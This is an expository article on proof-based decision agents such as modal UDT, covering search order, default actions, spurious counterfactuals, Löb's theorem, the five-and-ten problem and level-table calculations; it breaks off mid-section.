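# Search Order and Default Actions in Proof-Based Decision Agents

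## How a proof-searching agent picks an action

A proof-based decision agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs about what each action leads to. If it proves that one action yields a payoff of 10 and that the only alternative yields 5, it takes the first. The idea draws on mathematical logic and decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good. A small group of researchers developed it between about 2009 and 2015, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Such programs are far too slow for any real problem. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that they are still worth studying because a precise procedure for identifying the best available decision would define what "best available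 decision" means, even if no computer could run it.

The designer also has to decide in what order the program looks for proofs, when it stops looking, and what it does if it finds none. Some of these choices change which action the agent takes.

Wei Dai started this line of work with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code, and to compare the consequences of that code returning one output rather than another. Those consequences extend beyond the machine running the code, because any other program logically bound to give the same output gives it too. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the likely consequences, but Dai left open how the subroutine would do this. In *Controlling constant programs* (2010), Vladimir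 Nesov used the name ambient control for the idea that an agent influences its environment from anywhere its output makes a provable difference, not from one location. Vladimir Slepnev built on both and used a search for proofs to find the consequences that Dai's subroutine was meant to supply.

### The agent program and the world program

Slepnev (2010) set up the problem with two programs in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent program, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The world program, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, so each has exactly one output. The agent can read the source code of both.

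Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, fits this format easily. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The clear box always holds 1,000. The opaque box holds 1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take the opaque box alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the player would take both. Let action 1 be taking the opaque box alone and action 2 be taking both:

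```
def world():
    clear = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0      # the prediction
    if agent() == 1:                             # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

The prediction and the choice are two calls to the same program, so they always agree. The world program returns 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1, and 1,000 if the agent returns 2.

An agent that substitutes constants for its own calls, instead of searching for proofs, can choose the wrong action. Such an agent replaces each call to agent() with a constant, runs the world program once for each constant, and keeps the constant with the highest payoff. Readers raised this method at the time, and Nesov had an example where it fails. Suppose the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which looks nothing like agent() but always returns the same number. The agent replaces only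 calls to agent(), so it treats the prediction as fixed. Taking both boxes then looks better by 1,000 whatever the prediction is, so the agent returns 2 to take both. But agent2() also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the world program returns 1,000. A proof-searching agent can avoid this mistake by first proving that the two programs return the same number, and then deriving "action 1 leads to 1,000,000".

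Slepnev's agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also be used to reason about what computer programs do. It collects every theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U", where A is any action and U any utility. After finishing the search, it picks the theorem with the largest U and returns that theorem's A. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant theorems are short, and proving them requires only the text of world(). They are "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000", so the agent returns 1.

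### Implications with a false first half

In those theorems, "P implies Q" is a weaker claim than it looks. It rules out only the case in which P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, no matter what Q is. The agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, so "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0", and it would be true with any other number at the end. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev illustrates this by saying that any action the agent does not take would, in this sense, have made Santa appear.

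A deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, which makes it hard to express "what would happen if I did otherwise". Soares and Fallenstein observe that the question of what would follow from a different action seems ill-defined at first glance. An agent that compares its options still has to evaluate what would follow from each one.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example in which an agent chooses badly by relying on true implications. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent has two statements, that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. Relying on these, it takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true, the second because it describes what happened and the first because the agent did not take action 1. Slepnev concluded that the distinction between truth and provability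 might be the heart of decision theory.

Requiring proofs helps but does not remove the difficulty. If proofs can be long enough, PA can trace any program that halts and prove what it returns. PA can then prove that the program does not return anything else, which makes every absurd implication about the other actions provable. A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement "if I do A, I get U" that holds only because the agent provably does not do A. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that only returns "Low", where the available actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone looking for the program's best option searches for a proof that some action yields 3, and tries Med before High. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med yields 3, and the search identifies Med as the best action.

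Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this problem if its search is long enough to reach the genuine theorem about the best action. In Newcomb's problem, it finds the theorem that action 1 implies a utility U of 1,000,000, so the largest U in its collection is at least 1,000,000. The agent returns the action from the theorem with the largest U, which makes the first half of that theorem true. If PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the second half must also be true, so the agent gets that U. Only action 1 yields at least 1,000,000, so the agent must have returned 1.

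The collection may include spurious theorems, but they don't change the agent's choice. The agent ignores a spurious low payoff for action 1 because the genuine payoff is higher. If PA proved a spurious payoff of a billion for action 2, the agent would take action 2. PA would then have proved something false about an action the agent really took, which can't happen if PA is sound.

A related argument explains why the rejected options look coherent to the agent. Suppose it found two different payoffs for the same action. The world returns only one number, so the two theorems together imply that the agent does not take that action. PA could then prove in a few more lines that the action pays a trillion, and the agent would take an action that PA has proved it does not take. If PA is sound, the agent therefore cannot find two payoffs for one action, so long as the length limit leaves room for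 the extra lines. Nesov concludes that the actions not taken appear to the agent as consistent possible worlds, although they are not. Similar reasoning shows that the agent cannot learn its own choice early. In *Notion of preference in ambient control*, Nesov considers an agent that proves it will take action 2 while it still has time to search. It could go on to prove that action 1 yields 100,000, when the real figure is 1,000, and would then take action 1 after all.

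The guarantee is limited to worlds that depend only on the number the agent returns. Slepnev conceded in the discussion that no agent can do well everywhere if world() can inspect the agent's source code or count how long it takes to decide, since a world can then single out a given program and punish it. He later called the length limit a magic constant, because the designer can't tell from the world program how large to make it.

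### Löb's theorem

Dropping the length limit brings in a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X is provable in PA". Since whole numbers can encode proofs, □X is itself a statement about whole numbers, and PA can use it in its own proofs. One would expect PA to prove "if X is provable, then X" for every X, because that seems to be no more than PA vouching for its own reliability. Löb's theorem says that PA can do this only for statements it proves anyway:

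If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□X → X) → □X. Substituting a contradiction for X gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The argument that Slepnev's agent takes action 1 assumes that PA is sound. PA cannot prove this, so the agent cannot use the argument to predict its own action.

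Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates Löb's theorem with FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Suppose it plays a copy of itself, and let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes X true. PA can prove this implication, □X → X, from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and both programs cooperate.

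Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that when the programs have a limit on proof length, both searches succeed once the limit is large enough. Most people first guess the opposite, that each program waits for the other and neither finds a proof. The result gives a version of the theorem for searches that a computer could in principle carry out.

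Löb's theorem applies only when PA *proves* □X → X, not merely when the implication is true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets a puzzle in which a faulty proof that 2 = 1 relies only on the implication being true. Since 2 = 1 is unprovable, □(2 = 1) is false, which makes the implication true, but it doesn't follow that 2 = 1. For the theorem to apply to a decision agent, PA must be able to prove facts about how the agent's own search will go.

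### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with no limit on proof length cannot wait to see every proof, because there are infinitely many. The natural alternative is to stop once it has one theorem for each action, then take the action with the higher payoff. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines this kind of agent in what may be the simplest decision problem. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its payoff is the amount it takes.

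The agent can end up taking the 5. In the derivation below, A is the agent's action and U is the world's payoff. The asterisks mark two steps that need a special assumption.

1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5. This comes straight from the world program.
2. PA proves that line 1 is provable, since it can check the proof.
3. (∗) PA proves that the agent finds this theorem, and so puts down a payoff of 5 for taking the 5.
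4. Suppose now, inside PA, that A = 5 is provable.
5. Then A ≠ 10 is provable, because the agent takes only one action.
6. Then A = 10 → U = 0 is provable, because its first half is provably false.
7. (∗) Then the agent finds this theorem, and puts down a payoff of 0 for taking the 10.
8. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So PA has proved □(A = 5) → A = 5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

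If PA is sound, the agent does take the 5, and the supposition in line 4 is correct. The theorem that taking the 10 yields nothing is a spurious counterfactual, which is true only because the agent proved it and therefore took the 5. The agent makes this choice even though its code is working as written.

The problem is that each marked step moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any rival". In line 7, PA also proves that taking the 10 yields 10, and an agent that found that proof first would record a payoff of 10 and take the 10. The derivation works only if PA can prove that a proof of the 0 payoff, if one exists, comes before a proof of any other payoff for that action. Line 3 requires something similar for the payoff of taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen points out that the marked steps cannot be available for every agent. If they were, swapping the actions in the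 same nine lines would prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Theorists usually simplify the search by giving the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether any given statement has a proof in PA. The search then never runs out of time, and the only order that still matters is the order of the agent's queries. Suppose the first payoff the agent asks about is 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10. The agent then satisfies both marked steps and takes the 5.

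Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach the same bad result by another route. Their agent looks for a single proof that covers both actions, of the form "taking the 5 yields x, and taking the 10 yields y". If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0. If P is provable, the agent finds a proof and takes the 5, which makes both halves of P true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and with a long enough search the agent takes the 5. Any proof with x larger than y has the same effect, so the order in which the agent finds proofs does not matter here. The result depends on making the 5 the action the agent takes when it finds a proof and the 10 its default, and Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" in setting it up that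 way.

If an agent accepts any such proof and takes whichever action the proof supports, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. Searching short proofs first works in the plain version of the problem, where the genuine payoffs are very easy to prove. It fails if the designer replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, because the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length.

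One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested filtering out spurious theorems by calling an implication silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its antecedent. Slepnev answered that someone could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so make this test fail in the same kind of way. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on fine details of the order in which proofs appear, and Slepnev knew of no formal way to reason about those. I see no reason in the exchange to think a better measure of proof length would fix this.

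### What the designer has to settle

Anyone who writes down a complete agent of this type has to fix six things:

- The outcome order, meaning which payoff the agent looks for first. Asking about 0 first for the 10 is what made the nine-line derivation possible.
- The action order, meaning which action the agent tries first for the same payoff. It settles ties, and it was also the reason Med came out ahead of High for the program that always returns Low.
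- The stopping rule. Slepnev's 2010 agent reads every proof up to its limit before it acts, whereas modal UDT, a later design that tries payoffs from best to worst, acts on the first proof it finds.
- Whether to add a safeguard against spurious counterfactuals. The best-known one is the chicken rule, which tells the agent to take at once any action that it provably will not take.
- The default action, for when the search finds nothing usable. Practice varies a lot here. Slepnev suggested in 2010 that the agent might act at random or return zero, and the 2011 version just gives up. Soares and Fallenstein have their agent return whichever action comes first in alphabetical order.
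- The proof system. PA is the usual choice, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that it may be too weak when other agents in the environment are themselves searching for proofs about what this one will do.

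## Calculating what a specified agent will do

These six things determine which action the agent takes, but that action can be hard to work out. If the agent relies on a provability oracle, nobody can run the program to find out. For a large family of agents, though, a designer can calculate the action by hand, then repeat the calculation with a different search order or default action to see whether the result changes.

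### Modal UDT

The agent that researchers usually analyse in this way is modal UDT:

```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each action a, in the listed order:
        if PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            return a
return the default action
```

The definition includes the outcome order, but the designer still chooses the order of the actions, the default action, and whether to replace PA with a stronger system.

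In Slepnev's original version, described in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), the agent instead collects all its theorems before choosing the best, as Slepnev's 2010 agent did, and breaks ties by the order of the actions. (cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name. The post is dated 2017, but other researchers were already building on it in November 2014.) With an oracle, the two versions always take the same action, because the first success in a best-to-worst search is also the best entry in the full collection.

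### Turning programs into formulas

The calculation uses provability logic, often called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain variables that stand for statements, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the operator □ for "provable in PA". They contain no numbers or program code, so a translation into GL keeps very little of the original programs.

*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on the translation, reads each program's source code and writes down an equivalence that PA can prove about its output. In the five-and-ten problem, let A5 and A10 mean that the agent takes the 5 or the 10, and let U5 and U10 mean that the payoff is 5 or 10. The world program pays whatever the agent takes:

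- U10 ↔ A10
- U5 ↔ A5

The agent's formulas are longer, because finding a proof at different points in the search can lead to the same action. Suppose the designer lists "take 5" before "take 10". The search then tries four statements in this order: A5 → U10, A10 → U10, A5 → U5, A10 → U5. The agent takes the 10 if PA proves the second statement but not the first, or if PA proves the fourth but none of the first three. If taking the 10 is the default, the agent also takes it when PA proves none of the four.

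Most of this drops out. A10 → U10 follows directly from the world program, so the search never gets past it and the default never matters. What remains is that the agent takes the 10 unless PA proves A5 → U10:

A10 ↔ ¬□(A5 → U10)

U10 is equivalent to A10, and A5 is equivalent to "not A10", because the agent takes exactly one of the two. The statement inside the □ therefore becomes "if the agent does not take the 10, it takes the 10", which is a roundabout way of stating A10. The formula reduces to:

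A10 ↔ ¬□A10

So this agent takes the 10 unless PA proves that it takes the 10. It isn't obvious that this description determines an action.

It does, because the agent's formula refers to the world, and through the world to the agent's own action, only inside □. The world program can run the agent and use the result, so its formulas may contain A5 and A10 outside any □. If the agent also ran the world program, each would call the other forever, so the agent has to reason about the world by searching for proofs, and every proof search becomes a □ in the translation.

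Without the restriction, a self-referring formula can have no solution, as with X ↔ ¬X, or two, as with X ↔ X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every occurrence of X on the right-hand side is inside a □, there is a solution that does not contain X, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The encyclopedia uses the formula above, X ↔ ¬□X, as an example. Its solution is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so X is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. The agent that lists "take 5" first therefore takes the 10 if and only if PA is consistent.

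A program's output is a fact of arithmetic, not a formula of GL, so applying this to actual programs takes one more step. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that the uniqueness carries over to arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic satisfy the same formula of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. The sentence "the agent takes the 10" satisfies the agent's formula, so it must agree with the solution found in GL. Two agents with the same formulas therefore behave alike, even if their programmers used different languages or different ways of encoding proofs as numbers. The action order and the default appear in the formulas, so they can change what the agent does.

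### The level table

Solving the formulas by algebra is possible but slow. A level table gives the same answer by filling in numbered rows, starting from row 0, with one rule for provability:

□X is true in a row if X is true in every earlier row.

Row 0 has no earlier rows, so every □ statement is true there. The agent's first search therefore succeeds whatever the problem is, and the agent takes the first-listed action. The world's formulas then give the payoff for that row. The action and payoff determine which of the agent's "if I do this, I get that" statements are true in row 0, which in turn determines which □ statements are true in row 1. Later rows are calculated in the same way.

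The rule comes from the standard semantics for modal logics, which evaluates formulas at "possible worlds" and makes □X true at a world if X is true at every world accessible from it. In GL, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every chain of accessible worlds ends at a world from which no world is accessible. Row 0 is such a world. When no free variables are left, as here, a single line of worlds is enough, and the rows of the table are the worlds in that line.

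Each row also has a meaning in arithmetic. In row 0 everything is provable, so this row describes a situation in which PA is inconsistent. In row 1, PA is consistent but PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, is not. In row 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these systems are consistent, so no row describes reality. The real action is the one that appears in every row from some point on. LaVictoire's forum post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which announced the paper of the same name, describes the evaluation as reading off the outcome where PA is consistent, PA+1 is consistent, and so on up.

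The table always settles. A □ statement can change from true to false as the rows go on, but it can't change back, because a failure in one row makes it false in every later row. If two consecutive rows have the same □ entries, every later row will have them too. An agent with two actions and two possible outcomes has only four statements to look for, so if the world program contains no proof searches of its own, the table must settle by row 4, and it usually settles sooner.

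This makes the designer's question much easier than the general problem. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But once the agent and the world are fully specified, the number of □ statements limits the number of rows.

### Five-and-ten in both orders

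Suppose first that the designer lists "take 10" before "take 5". The agent begins by looking for a proof that taking the 10 yields 10. That statement is true in every row, because the world program pays whatever the agent takes. The search therefore succeeds at once in every row, and the agent always takes the 10.

With "take 5" listed first, the agent begins with the statement that taking the 5 yields 10:

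| Row | Is "take 5 → get 10" provable? | Is "take 10 → get 10" provable? | Action | Is "take 5 → get 10" true in this row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | take 5 | no |
| 1 | no | yes | take 10 | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | take 10 | yes |
| 3 and later | no | yes | take 10 | yes |

In row 0 the first search succeeds, so the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. This makes "take 5 → get 10" false in row 0. A statement is provable in a row only if it is true in every earlier row, so this one is not provable in row 1. The agent goes on to the next statement, which is provable, and takes the 10. "Take 5 → get 10" is then true in row 1, because the agent does not take the 5, but it is still not provable in row 2 because it was false in row 0. The agent therefore takes the 10 in every later row.

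Both search orders lead to the same real action, but the agents are not equivalent. A statement is provable in PA if it is true in every row. With "take 10" first, PA proves that the agent takes the 10. With "take 5" first, row 0 is an exception, so the proof requires PA+1, whose extra axiom rules out row 0. Another program that reads the agent's source code and searches for a PA proof that the agent takes the 10 would find one for the first agent but not for the second.

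The version with "take 10" first also has a spurious counterfactual. PA proves that the agent takes the 10, so it also proves that taking the 5 yields 10. This does no harm, since the agent already gets the best outcome. Slepnev originally wrote that the design made such statements unprovable, but Fallenstein corrected this in a reply with the same example. Fallenstein claimed instead that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals, and Slepnev accepted this.

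The table also reproduces the bad result from the nine-line derivation. That agent first checked whether PA proves that taking the 10 yields 0, and took the 5 if so. Nothing in this world yields 0, so "taking the 10 yields 0" can be true only if the agent takes the 5. The agent's formula is therefore A5 ↔ □A5. Row 0 gives 5, which makes □A5 true in row 1, so row 1 also gives 5, and the same happens in every later row. The rule for □ already includes Löb's theorem, so the calculation doesn't need a separate step for it.

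### Two programs in one table

The same method works when two programs search for proofs about each other. In Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explainer, FairBot, which needs a proof of its opponent's cooperation, plays against a program that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. The table needs a column for each program:

| Row | FairBot | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
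| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |
| 3 and later | defects | cooperates |

In row 0 both proof searches succeed, so FairBot cooperates and its opponent defects. In row 1 FairBot can no longer prove that its opponent cooperates, so it defects from then on. The opponent still defects in row 1, because FairBot cooperated in the only earlier row. By row 2 FairBot has defected once, so the opponent's search fails and the opponent cooperates. So in reality FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates.

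Arbital solves the match by algebra and finds the correct formula for the opponent, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥, meaning that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The page then calls this formula "arithmetically false", but it is true if PA is sound. This matches the table, where the opponent cooperates in row 2 and every later row. The page's conclusion that FairBot defects is still correct, but it doesn't follow from the reason given.

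### Having a computer do it

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had already written a program to work out how two agents of this kind would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper. LaVictoire recalls that the group found nothing better than an earlier agent called Masquerade until they had this program. They then found PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against an agent that always cooperates.

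Fallenstein had wished for an "interpreter" that would let someone write UDT as an ordinary program with calls to an oracle, and then use modal logic to work out what it does. Fallenstein and Nate Soares built one by extending Barasz and Herreshoff's program, which is in the programming language Haskell. Their modal UDT function takes three inputs:

- a number that sets the proof system, with 0 for PA, 1 for PA+1 and so on
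- the world program
- the default action

The function's body follows the pseudocode almost line by line, looping over outcomes, then over actions within each outcome, and testing for provability. A designer can test a different default by changing one argument, but there is no argument for the order of the actions. The loop uses the order in which the programmer listed them when defining the type, so someone could change the tie-breaking rule accidentally by tidying up that list.

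The two tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. In the program's output, modal UDT takes its default action. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier worked through the problem on a whiteboard and believed they had proved a different result. They rechecked their proof and found a mistake, and the corrected proof gave the same result as the program. Fallenstein had warned that they wrote the code quickly and could not guarantee that it was correct, but with the proof by hand, the result for this problem at least no longer depends on the code.

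Later projects have formalised GL in software that checks mathematical proofs. Brogi (2023) does this in HOL Light and provides a procedure for deciding whether a formula is a theorem. There are also at least two versions in the proof-checking language Lean. *GL.Logic.Semantics* defines the possible-worlds models used above and includes a checked proof that substituting formulas for variables preserves validity. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* covers provability logics more broadly, and its developers were still updating it in July 2026. None of these projects formalises modal UDT, so someone who wanted a fully checked evaluator for decision agents could build on them but would still have to formalise the translation from programs to formulas.

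### What the formulas leave out

GL has no quantifiers, so it can't express "for every action" or "for some payoff" directly. The translation instead gives each action and each outcome its own variable, which works only if there are finitely many. An agent whose payoff could be any whole number needs a different treatment.

The method also does not cover programs that respond to another program's source code rather than its behavior. Barasz and colleagues give the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot defects against a copy that has been rewritten, even if the copy still behaves identically, and they prove that no formula of the required kind can describe a program like CliqueBot. For the same reason, the method does not cover a world program that punishes agents for their source code.

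A commenter on Arbital's page had come to prefer logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, because provability logic is more restrictive. The commenter now saw contests between agents based on provability logic as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory, and no longer as an essential part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research. That seems a fair view of provability logic's wider usefulness, but it doesn't affect the calculation for an agent that fits the format.

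The table's biggest omission is running time, at least for a designer who wants to build something closer to a real program. Each row shows whether a □ statement is true or false, but not how long a proof is or how long the agent would take to find it. Barasz and colleagues openly call their move from algorithms to logic a "bait-and-switch". They defend it on the grounds that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, like the one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, so their results also hold for programs with a suitable limit. The designer can't work out from the table how large that limit has to be.

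## Choosing which outcomes and actions to search for first

Modal UDT's outer loop goes through the payoffs from best to worst, and its inner loop goes through the actions. A designer could instead start from the worst payoff, or swap the loops so that the agent finishes with one action before it looks at the next. In the five-and-ten problem, either change can halve the agent's payoff.

### The order of the loops

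Most of these cases don't need a level table. An agent that stops at the first theorem it finds of the form "action a leads to payoff u" takes a. If PA is sound, the agent then gets u, for the same reason Slepnev's 2010 agent does.

With the best payoff first, the agent gets 10 whichever action the designer lists first, as the calculation for modal UDT showed.

If the agent searches for the worst payoff first, the search never continues beyond 5, because "taking the 5 yields 5" is a theorem. Nothing in this world yields less than 5, so the agent gets exactly 5. The order of the actions makes no difference here either, and neither does adding a payoff of 0 to the start of the list.

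If the designer swaps the loops, the agent tries every payoff for the first-listed action before it moves on to the other. One of those searches must succeed, because the true payoff of each action follows from the world program. The agent takes the first action as soon as that search succeeds, so it never considers the other one.

Swapping the loops is harmless if the agent doesn't stop early. The general agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* also goes through the actions in its outer loop, but it records every provable pair of action and payoff and compares them at the end.

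| Outer loop | When the agent acts | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| payoffs, best first | at the first proof | the 10 |
| payoffs, worst first | at the first proof | the 5 |
| actions | at the first proof | whichever action comes first |
| actions | after collecting every proof | the 10 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies the best-first version to a blackmail problem. A researcher who has read the agent's source code can threaten it with a loss of 150 million unless it pays 100 million, but makes the threat only if they predict that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0 (no threat), −100 (the agent pays) and −150 (the agent refuses). An agent that would refuse never receives the threat, so "refusing yields 0" is a theorem, and the best-first agent refuses and gets 0.

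A worst-first agent would pay and end up with −100. Its search can't continue past −100, because "paying yields −100" is a theorem, and −150 never happens, because the researcher doesn't threaten an agent that would refuse. The two agents have the same preferences and can prove the same facts about the researcher, so they differ only in the direction in which they search the outcomes.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a short argument that best-first search works when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take some action. PA would then prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it, which is a contradiction. They conclude that PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions.

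That conclusion is too strong. The agent may first find a proof that an action listed earlier reaches the best outcome, and then it never considers the action that PA has ruled out. This happens in the five-and-ten problem when "take 10" is listed first, where PA proves that the agent won't take the 5. The intended result still holds, because an agent that stops at the first proof gets the payoff it was searching for. A best-first search stops at or before the highest payoff that some action provably yields, so the agent receives at least that much.

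### An agent with a separate list for each action

These comparisons use one list of payoffs for all the actions. Benson-Tilsen analysed a more flexible agent in 2014, which has a separate list for each action. Its actions are numbered from 1 to n:

```
for each action a:
    for each payoff u on the list for a:
        if PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            store u for action a
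            go on to the next action
return the action with the highest stored payoff
    (in a tie, the highest-numbered one)
```

The agent uses a provability oracle. It stops at the first proof for each action, but it doesn't act until it has a stored payoff for every action.

The model assumes that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. It also assumes that the world is "transparent", meaning that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. Each list contains every possible payoff, so the agent always finds at least one proof for each action. The lists can be infinite, because each search ends when it reaches the true payoff, if not before.

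In a world like this, the agent could avoid spurious theorems more easily by working out what *any* program that returns action a would get, without referring to its own output. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this would evaluate the actions correctly. The model is still self-referential because it is meant to help explain agents that use logic to recognise other copies of themselves, and those agents have to reason about their own output.

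### Only two payoffs matter for each action

Even if a list contains millions of payoffs, the agent can store only either the first one, called the first guess below, or the true payoff.

To see why, take an action whose true payoff is 7. PA proves that the action yields 7, so the search stops at 7 unless it succeeds earlier. Suppose it succeeded at 3, and 3 was not the first guess. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. From that, PA could also prove the statement with the first guess, so the search would have stopped there before reaching 3.

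So the agent stores the first guess if PA proves that the agent won't take the action, and the true payoff otherwise. This argument can also be formalized in PA, which matters for the proof below.

The designer can therefore put everything after the first entry in any order. A list that starts with 10 and then runs 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the same behaviour as one that runs from 10 down to 0. The order of later entries does matter for modal UDT, because it acts on the first proof it finds. In a world where one action yields 0 and the other yields 5, a modal UDT agent that searched for 10, then 0, then 5 would take the action that yields 0.

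### Which action the agent takes

Benson-Tilsen's theorem determines the agent's action from only the first guesses and the true payoffs. Here f(a) is the first guess for action a, and u(a) is its true payoff. One action's value *beats* another's if it is larger or, under the tie-breaking rule, if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action.

- Action a is *above* action b if u(a) beats u(b). Otherwise it is below b.
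- Action a *dominates* action b if both u(a) and f(a) beat f(b).
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem says that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

The proof starts by supposing that the agent takes action k. If PA is sound, it can't prove a false payoff for an action the agent really takes, so the agent has stored the true payoff u(k). Action k could fail to be safe in two ways, and Löb's theorem rules out both.

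Suppose b is an action above k that k does not dominate. The agent preferred k, so u(k) beats the value it stored for b. That value can't be u(b), which beats u(k), so it is f(b). Since u(k) beats f(b) and k doesn't dominate b, f(k) can't also beat f(b), so f(b) beats f(k). PA can prove that the agent stores f(b), because the statement is provable and comes first on the list.

Suppose, inside PA, that "the agent does not take k" is provable. Then the agent stores f(k) for action k. But f(b) beats f(k), so the agent does not take k. PA therefore proves that if "the agent does not take k" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take k. But the agent does take k, so PA would have proved something false.

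Let c be an action below k that dominates k. Suppose again, inside PA, that "the agent does not take k" is provable, so the agent stores f(k). For c it stores either f(c) or u(c). Both are greater than f(k) because c dominates k, so the agent does not take k. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of the false statement that the agent does not take k.

The agent always takes some action, so at least one action is safe. There can't be a second, because a safe action must dominate every action above it, and no action below it can dominate it. Suppose k is safe. Then k dominates every action above it, so none of those actions is safe. No action below k dominates k, so none of those is safe either.

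A designer can find the safe action in one pass through the list by comparing two actions at a time. If one dominates the other, the designer keeps it. If neither does, the designer keeps the one with the higher true payoff. The designer then compares the kept action with the next one on the list, and the agent takes the action that remains at the end.

### The theorem as a level table

A level table makes the theorem easier to picture. In each row, PA counts as proving that the agent won't take an action if the agent hasn't taken it in any earlier row. So each action keeps its first guess through the first row in which the agent takes it, and has its true payoff in every later row.

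Suppose three actions have true payoffs of 6, 8 and 10, and the designer's first guesses for them are 9, 7 and 5:

| Row | Stored for action 1 | Stored for action 2 | Stored for action 3 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 and later | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

In row 0 the agent takes action 1, which has the highest first guess. Action 1's true payoff is only 6, so in row 1 the agent switches to action 2, which has a guess of 7. Action 2's true payoff is 8, which is more than the guess of 5 for action 3, so the agent stays with action 2. It gets 8, when it could have had 10.

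The process resembles a shopper who visits stores in order of how good their advertisements look, and stops once the best offer so far beats anything the remaining stores advertise. The shopper may miss the best offer if it is at a store with a modest advertisement. Similarly, the agent here would take action 2 even if action 3 yielded a utility of a trillion. The low guess for action 3 would remain provable because PA can prove that the agent doesn't take action 3.

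### Five-and-ten with different first guesses

The true payoffs in the five-and-ten problem are 5 and 10, so the first guesses and the numbering of the actions decide everything.

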